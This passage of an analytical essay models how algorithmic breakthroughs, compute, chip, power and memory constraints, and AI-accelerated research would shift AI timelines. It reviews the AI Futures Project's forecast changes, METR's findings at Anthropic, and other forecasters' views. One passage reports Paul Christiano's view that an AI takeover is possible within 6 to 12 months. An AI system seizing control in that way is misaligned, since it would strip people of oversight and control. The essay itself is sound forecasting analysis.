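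The most likely jump is in how fast and cheaply models run, perhaps severalfold and occasionally tenfold, as the big manufacturers add specialised chips to systems they already sell. Customers would get this improvement over a few product generations. Training compute would benefit less, mostly through faster reinforcement learning and GPUs freed from running models. A hundredfold jump from analogue or photonic chips remains possible in principle, but a believable case for one would start with the measured power use of a complete machine running a model with tens of billions of parameters.

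## How much sooner or later would each change bring advanced AI?

A one-off tenfold gain from a new algorithm would bring any given level of AI ability forward by about ten months. A lasting change in the rate of progress could move the date by years in either direction. The forecasters who shortened their timelines most in November 2026 did so because they concluded that the rate had changed.

### One milestone on several paths

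Take a milestone that needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's best models have. The figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows how much effective compute a given ability will need. If effective compute multiplies by *g* each year and a discovery adds a one-off gain of *J*, the wait is

years = ln(1,000 / *J*) / ln *g*

| Path | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to the milestone |
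|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 15x | 2.6 |
| A one-off 10x discovery, then the old trend | 15x | 1.7 |
| Algorithmic progress doubles in speed | 45x | 1.8 |
| Growth of compute halves | 6.7x | 3.6 |
| Growth of compute and algorithmic progress both halve | 3.9x | 5.1 |

Speed here means the slope on a logarithmic chart. Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress therefore turns 3x a year into 9x, and halving the speed of compute growth turns 5x a year into about 2.2x.

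A slowdown delays the milestone by more than a speed-up by the same factor brings it forward. Doubling the overall pace would bring the milestone forward by 1.3 years, while halving the pace would delay it by 2.6 years.

The time saved can also depend on how far away the milestone is. If it needed a million times as much effective compute rather than 1,000 times, the discovery would still save ten months, but the faster algorithmic progress would save a year and a half. Self-sustaining acceleration would save even more. If each doubling of effective compute took 10% less time than the last, AI would reach the 1,000x milestone in 1.7 years, the same as with the discovery. It would reach the millionfold milestone in 2.2 years, compared with 4.3 years with the discovery and 5.1 on the trend.

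### When a discovery arrives late

Developers need time to tune a new method and train a large model with it. The next table shows the wait for the 1,000x milestone if each change takes effect only after a delay.

| Delay before the change takes effect | 10x discovery | Algorithmic progress doubles in speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 1 year | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 2 years | 2.0 years | 2.4 years |
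| 3 years | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |

A year's delay doesn't reduce the gain from a discovery that causes a one-time jump, because the jump multiplies all the effective compute that developers have by the time they adopt it. A change in the rate of progress has less effect with every month of delay. Reasoning models spread to OpenAI's rivals within about six months, so for a jump like that, the size of the gain matters much more than the speed of adoption.

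### AI-driven research

AI has probably sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. If that speed-up continued, the milestone would arrive in 1.5 to 2.0 years instead of 2.6. A company with no speed-up, which is what Google reported in October, would still take 2.6 years.

These dates assume that the speed-up stays constant, but it could grow as AI takes over more of the work. In Davidson and Houlden's median simulation, software improvements alone produce 3.2 years' worth of progress in the first year after AI replaces all of a company's researchers. The milestone is 2.6 years away on the trend, so AI would reach it within a year of taking over the research. Most of the uncertainty is then about when AI replaces the researchers.

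### When a better chip means more compute

A more energy-efficient chip gives a developer more compute only if electricity is the limiting factor. The table shows what a chip ten times as efficient would be worth, assuming it costs the same, runs at the same speed and can train models.

| What limits the developer | Extra compute | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, and the whole data centre becomes ten times as efficient | 10x | 10 months |
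| Electricity, but only the GPUs improve | 1.6x | 2 months |
| Money, at 2023 prices | 1.09x | 11 days |
| Supply of chips or memory | none | none |

The second row uses Epoch AI's estimate that GPUs draw about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. In the first two rows, the developer also has to get enough extra chips to use the power it saves.

Manufacturing delays reduce these gains. If the new chip took two years to reach large data centres, its lead over conventional chips would shrink to about fivefold by then, and the milestone would arrive about half a year early at best. Chips that can run models but not train them would help less. In the previous section's example, they sped up reinforcement learning and so cut the cost of training by a factor of 1.6, which would bring the milestone forward by about two months.

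The 5x annual growth in compute already includes ordinary improvements in chips, so they don't count as a break in the trend. Chips' performance per dollar has recently risen by about 49% a year. If it stopped rising and spending kept growing as before, the milestone would arrive in 3.0 years. If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving, it would take 4.6 years.

### What could slow the growth of compute?

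In autumn 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. With chips improving at their recent pace, Anthropic can buy about 6x as much compute each year as the year before, and OpenAI about 4.5x.

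*The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) describes growing fear among the lenders who fund the boom. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's construction plans that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both could be right, since lenders may become nervous well before they stop lending. But Anthropic's spending can't keep growing at its present rate of 4x a year for long. At that rate, it would pass $1 trillion a year in about 2.3 years, and Epoch AI estimates that all companies' combined capital spending on AI is nearly that much now.

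The total supply of chips sets another limit. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to match.

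The leading companies' compute can grow faster than the world's total only if their share of it rises. Suppose a company has a tenth of the world's AI compute and grows its compute 5x a year while the total grows 2.5x. Its share doubles each year, so after 3.3 years it has all the world's AI compute. From then on its compute can grow only 2.5x a year, and each further thousandfold gain in effective compute takes 3.4 years instead of 2.6. This slowdown would probably come too late to affect the 1,000x milestone much, but it would delay later ones. Epoch AI expects it could begin within a few years.

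Electricity could limit individual sites earlier. Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3x a year. With chips also becoming 40% more efficient each year, the computing power used in a training run of fixed length at the largest site could grow about 3.2x a year. To sustain 5x a year, developers would have to train for longer, use lower precision or spread runs across several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

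Plans are also far ahead of construction. Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, and Epoch AI projected that it would have more than 9 by 2029. In October, The Week's *Data centers* (2026) warned that growth may soon hit a bottleneck. Epoch AI's researchers had argued in late 2025 that power is less of an obstacle than most people think. The largest sites have so far kept growing at a steady exponential rate, which supports the researchers' view.

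Memory is the clearest shortage. Its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that SK Hynix, the leading maker of the fast memory used in AI chips, had reportedly sold its entire 2026 output. If the price of memory doubled and nothing else changed, the components of an average AI chip would cost 63% more. A one-off rise like that would set the trend back by only about two months, but a lasting limit on memory production would be worse because it would slow growth every year.

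Training and serving customers compete for the same chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Companies might respond by moving chips from training to serving paying customers, although the extra revenue would also help them buy more chips. No single shortage had clearly slowed the two leading companies by late 2026, but growth of 5x a year until 2030 would require almost everything in the supply chain to speed up.

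### Would algorithmic progress slow as well?

Whether halving the growth of compute puts the milestone 3.6 or 5.1 years away depends on how much compute researchers need to make discoveries.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) collected 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for each original paper. Nine needed almost no compute because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently. For the rest, the compute used grew about 2.5x a year.

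Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a strict limit on compute. They could have developed about half if the limit were the compute used to train GPT-2, and also about half if it were eight H100 chips. The Transformer took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on a single machine. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

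The estimates leave out failed experiments and later large-scale tests, so they understate the compute used. But researchers who were short of compute would have used it more carefully. If Barnett's trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and a compute limit that would once have been harmless could start to slow research. However, the trend may partly reflect researchers using whatever compute they have, so it isn't a reliable guide to how much they need.

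If compute grew more slowly, researchers might find just as many ideas but gain less from each. The Transformer, for example, took little compute to discover, but Gundlach and colleagues found that most of its advantage appeared only at large scale.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite assumption, that compute for experiments is the only thing limiting algorithmic progress. They use the same research equation as the models of a software intelligence explosion, but with experimental compute *E* in place of research effort. Once growth settles down, it gives

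growth rate of algorithms = (*m*/*b*) × growth rate of *E*

where *m*/*b* is the returns to research. If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, the whole of AI progress becomes proportional to the growth of compute. When compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

This result depends on a steady relationship between a model's compute and its time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues tested for this relationship in two families of open models, each trained in nearly the same way at several sizes. Tenfold more compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. The same slope fitted both families fairly well over four orders of magnitude of compute, with some levelling off among the largest models.

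They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The 50% time horizon then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling off among the largest models is real, the delays are longer still, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

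The forecast's assumption that the horizon doubles every seven months is out of date, since METR's latest estimate is about 3.6 months. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly 12 hours in February 2026. From there, a doubling every 3.6 months would reach a month of work, about 167 hours, in spring 2027. The slowdown projected for 2028 would then come too late to delay that milestone, though both the starting point and the later measurements are very uncertain.

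METR's findings at Anthropic are also evidence against strict proportionality between progress and compute growth, since progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. In a version of Whitfill and colleagues' model where human researchers matter too, halving compute growth slows progress by about 45%, which would put the 1,000x milestone 4.6 years away. Their model assumes that a software intelligence explosion can't happen, so it describes how bad a compute slowdown could be if AI researchers can't make up for it.

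### The forecast that moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has changed its forecast dates several times in a year. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, partly because the group expected AI to speed up research less before then. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it to write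 code.

The group's favourite method in August, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced, extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. It assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially:

months left = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>((target − 1) / (present − 1))

Kokotajlo used a present speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.04x, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the same formula would give spring 2030. The date therefore depends heavily on the estimate of the present speed-up, which comes from a company's surveys of its own staff.

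The full model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also uses revenue and time horizons to estimate the capability needed, and it simulates how automation changes the pace of research. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, but he chose the inputs for all of them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% to allow for unknown problems. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

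Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the assessment implied a 1.7x speed-up from AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Every member of the team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

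| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

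The last method produces the earliest date and is the least well supported. Discarding simulations that don't match an observation is a reasonable way to update a model, but when fewer than 4% remain, the new forecast depends on the model's most extreme cases, which its designers had the least reason to check. The remaining simulations also tend to have very fast growth in AI's research ability, since that is how the model reaches 1.7x so soon. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the model forecast slower progress.

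The methods don't independently confirm the result, because most of them use data from one company. A surprising result should also raise doubts about the measurement as well as the model. Suppose METR would find a speed-up of about 1.7x half the time if that were the true figure, and a tenth of the time if the truth were much lower. Starting from a 4% chance, the finding raises the probability of a real 1.7x speed-up to only about 17%. These numbers are invented, and the 4% may have been too low. But the group's new dates require both METR's central estimate and its 80% share for AI to be about right.

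### Forecasters who expect a slower course

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks AI will progress more slowly than the new forecasts predict. He had largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. Besides his point about the growth in compute for experiments, he objects to the productivity figures that would explain the whole acceleration. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models.

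OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median answer was to give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep frontier AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a 1.3x gain for each researcher and about a 1.1x gain in overall progress. The comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and he expects the true effect to be somewhat higher. A 1.7x gain in overall progress would bring the 1,000x milestone about ten months sooner than a 1.1x gain.

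He also doubts that automating AI research would lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Progress in other fields may need data that AI systems can't generate, and METR's report gives no evidence about that step from AI research to other fields. This objection seems stronger against the group's forecast for white-collar work than against its forecast for AI research.

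Davidson takes a middle position. He regards the METR report as strong evidence for earlier automation of AI research and moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards. The report is evidence against the view that extra research labour barely helps without more compute, but it can't show whether a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration once progress reaches several times today's pace.

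Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Smooth progress can also be fast, and Paul Christiano, who argued for smooth progress in the debate with Yudkowsky, now predicts very rapid progress soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

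Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work suggests that AI may be further from the milestone than test scores imply. If reaching the milestone takes ten times as much effective compute as a forecaster assumed, it arrives ten months later, which cancels the time saved by a 10x discovery.

### Putting a break into a forecast

Forecasting models can include a possible break in the trend. *Bio Anchors*, Cotra's 2020 forecast, estimated when AI developers could afford the compute for human-level AI by comparing it with biological systems. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Davidson's 2023 version added AI that improves itself, and the median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043. Progress has since been faster than even that version predicted, although AI has barely begun to improve itself, so the error must lie mainly in the trend the model assumed without self-improvement.

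Another way to forecast is to treat a break in the trend as a separate path with its own probability. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt judged that most scenarios with full automation of AI research before 2028 would involve a large breakthrough that broke the trend. Treating the break separately makes it easier to see which evidence should change the forecast.

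The next table compares waits for the 1,000x milestone. On the trend path, the forecaster is 90% confident that the wait will be between 1.9 and 3.4 years. The fast break is a 100x discovery, which cuts the typical wait to 0.9 years. In the slow break, spending on chips stops growing and algorithmic progress slows in proportion, so the typical wait is 10.3 years.

| Forecast | 5% chance of arriving before | Median | 5% chance of arriving after |
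|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 1.9 years | 2.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 10% chance of the fast break | 0.9 years | 2.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 10% chance of the slow break | 1.9 years | 2.6 years | 10.3 years |
| 10% chance of each | 0.9 years | 2.6 years | 10.3 years |

Either break alone moves the median date by less than a month. Together they leave the median unchanged but make the 90% range more than six times as wide. A break with a 4% chance each year has about a 10% chance of happening before the trend reaches the milestone, so assuming a 10% chance is not extreme.

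The median is sensitive to the chance of a break only when that chance is close to one half. In this example, raising the chance of the fast break from 40% to 60% brings the median forward from 2.1 years to 1.0. Tadepalli found self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of his simulations, so a small change in his inputs could move the median of a forecast built on them from one path to the other. This sensitivity can also make disagreements look larger than they are. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project fall on opposite sides of 50% for 2027, but their probabilities may be fairly close. Mowshowitz recommends plans that would work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027, which is sensible for anyone whose forecast has two peaks.
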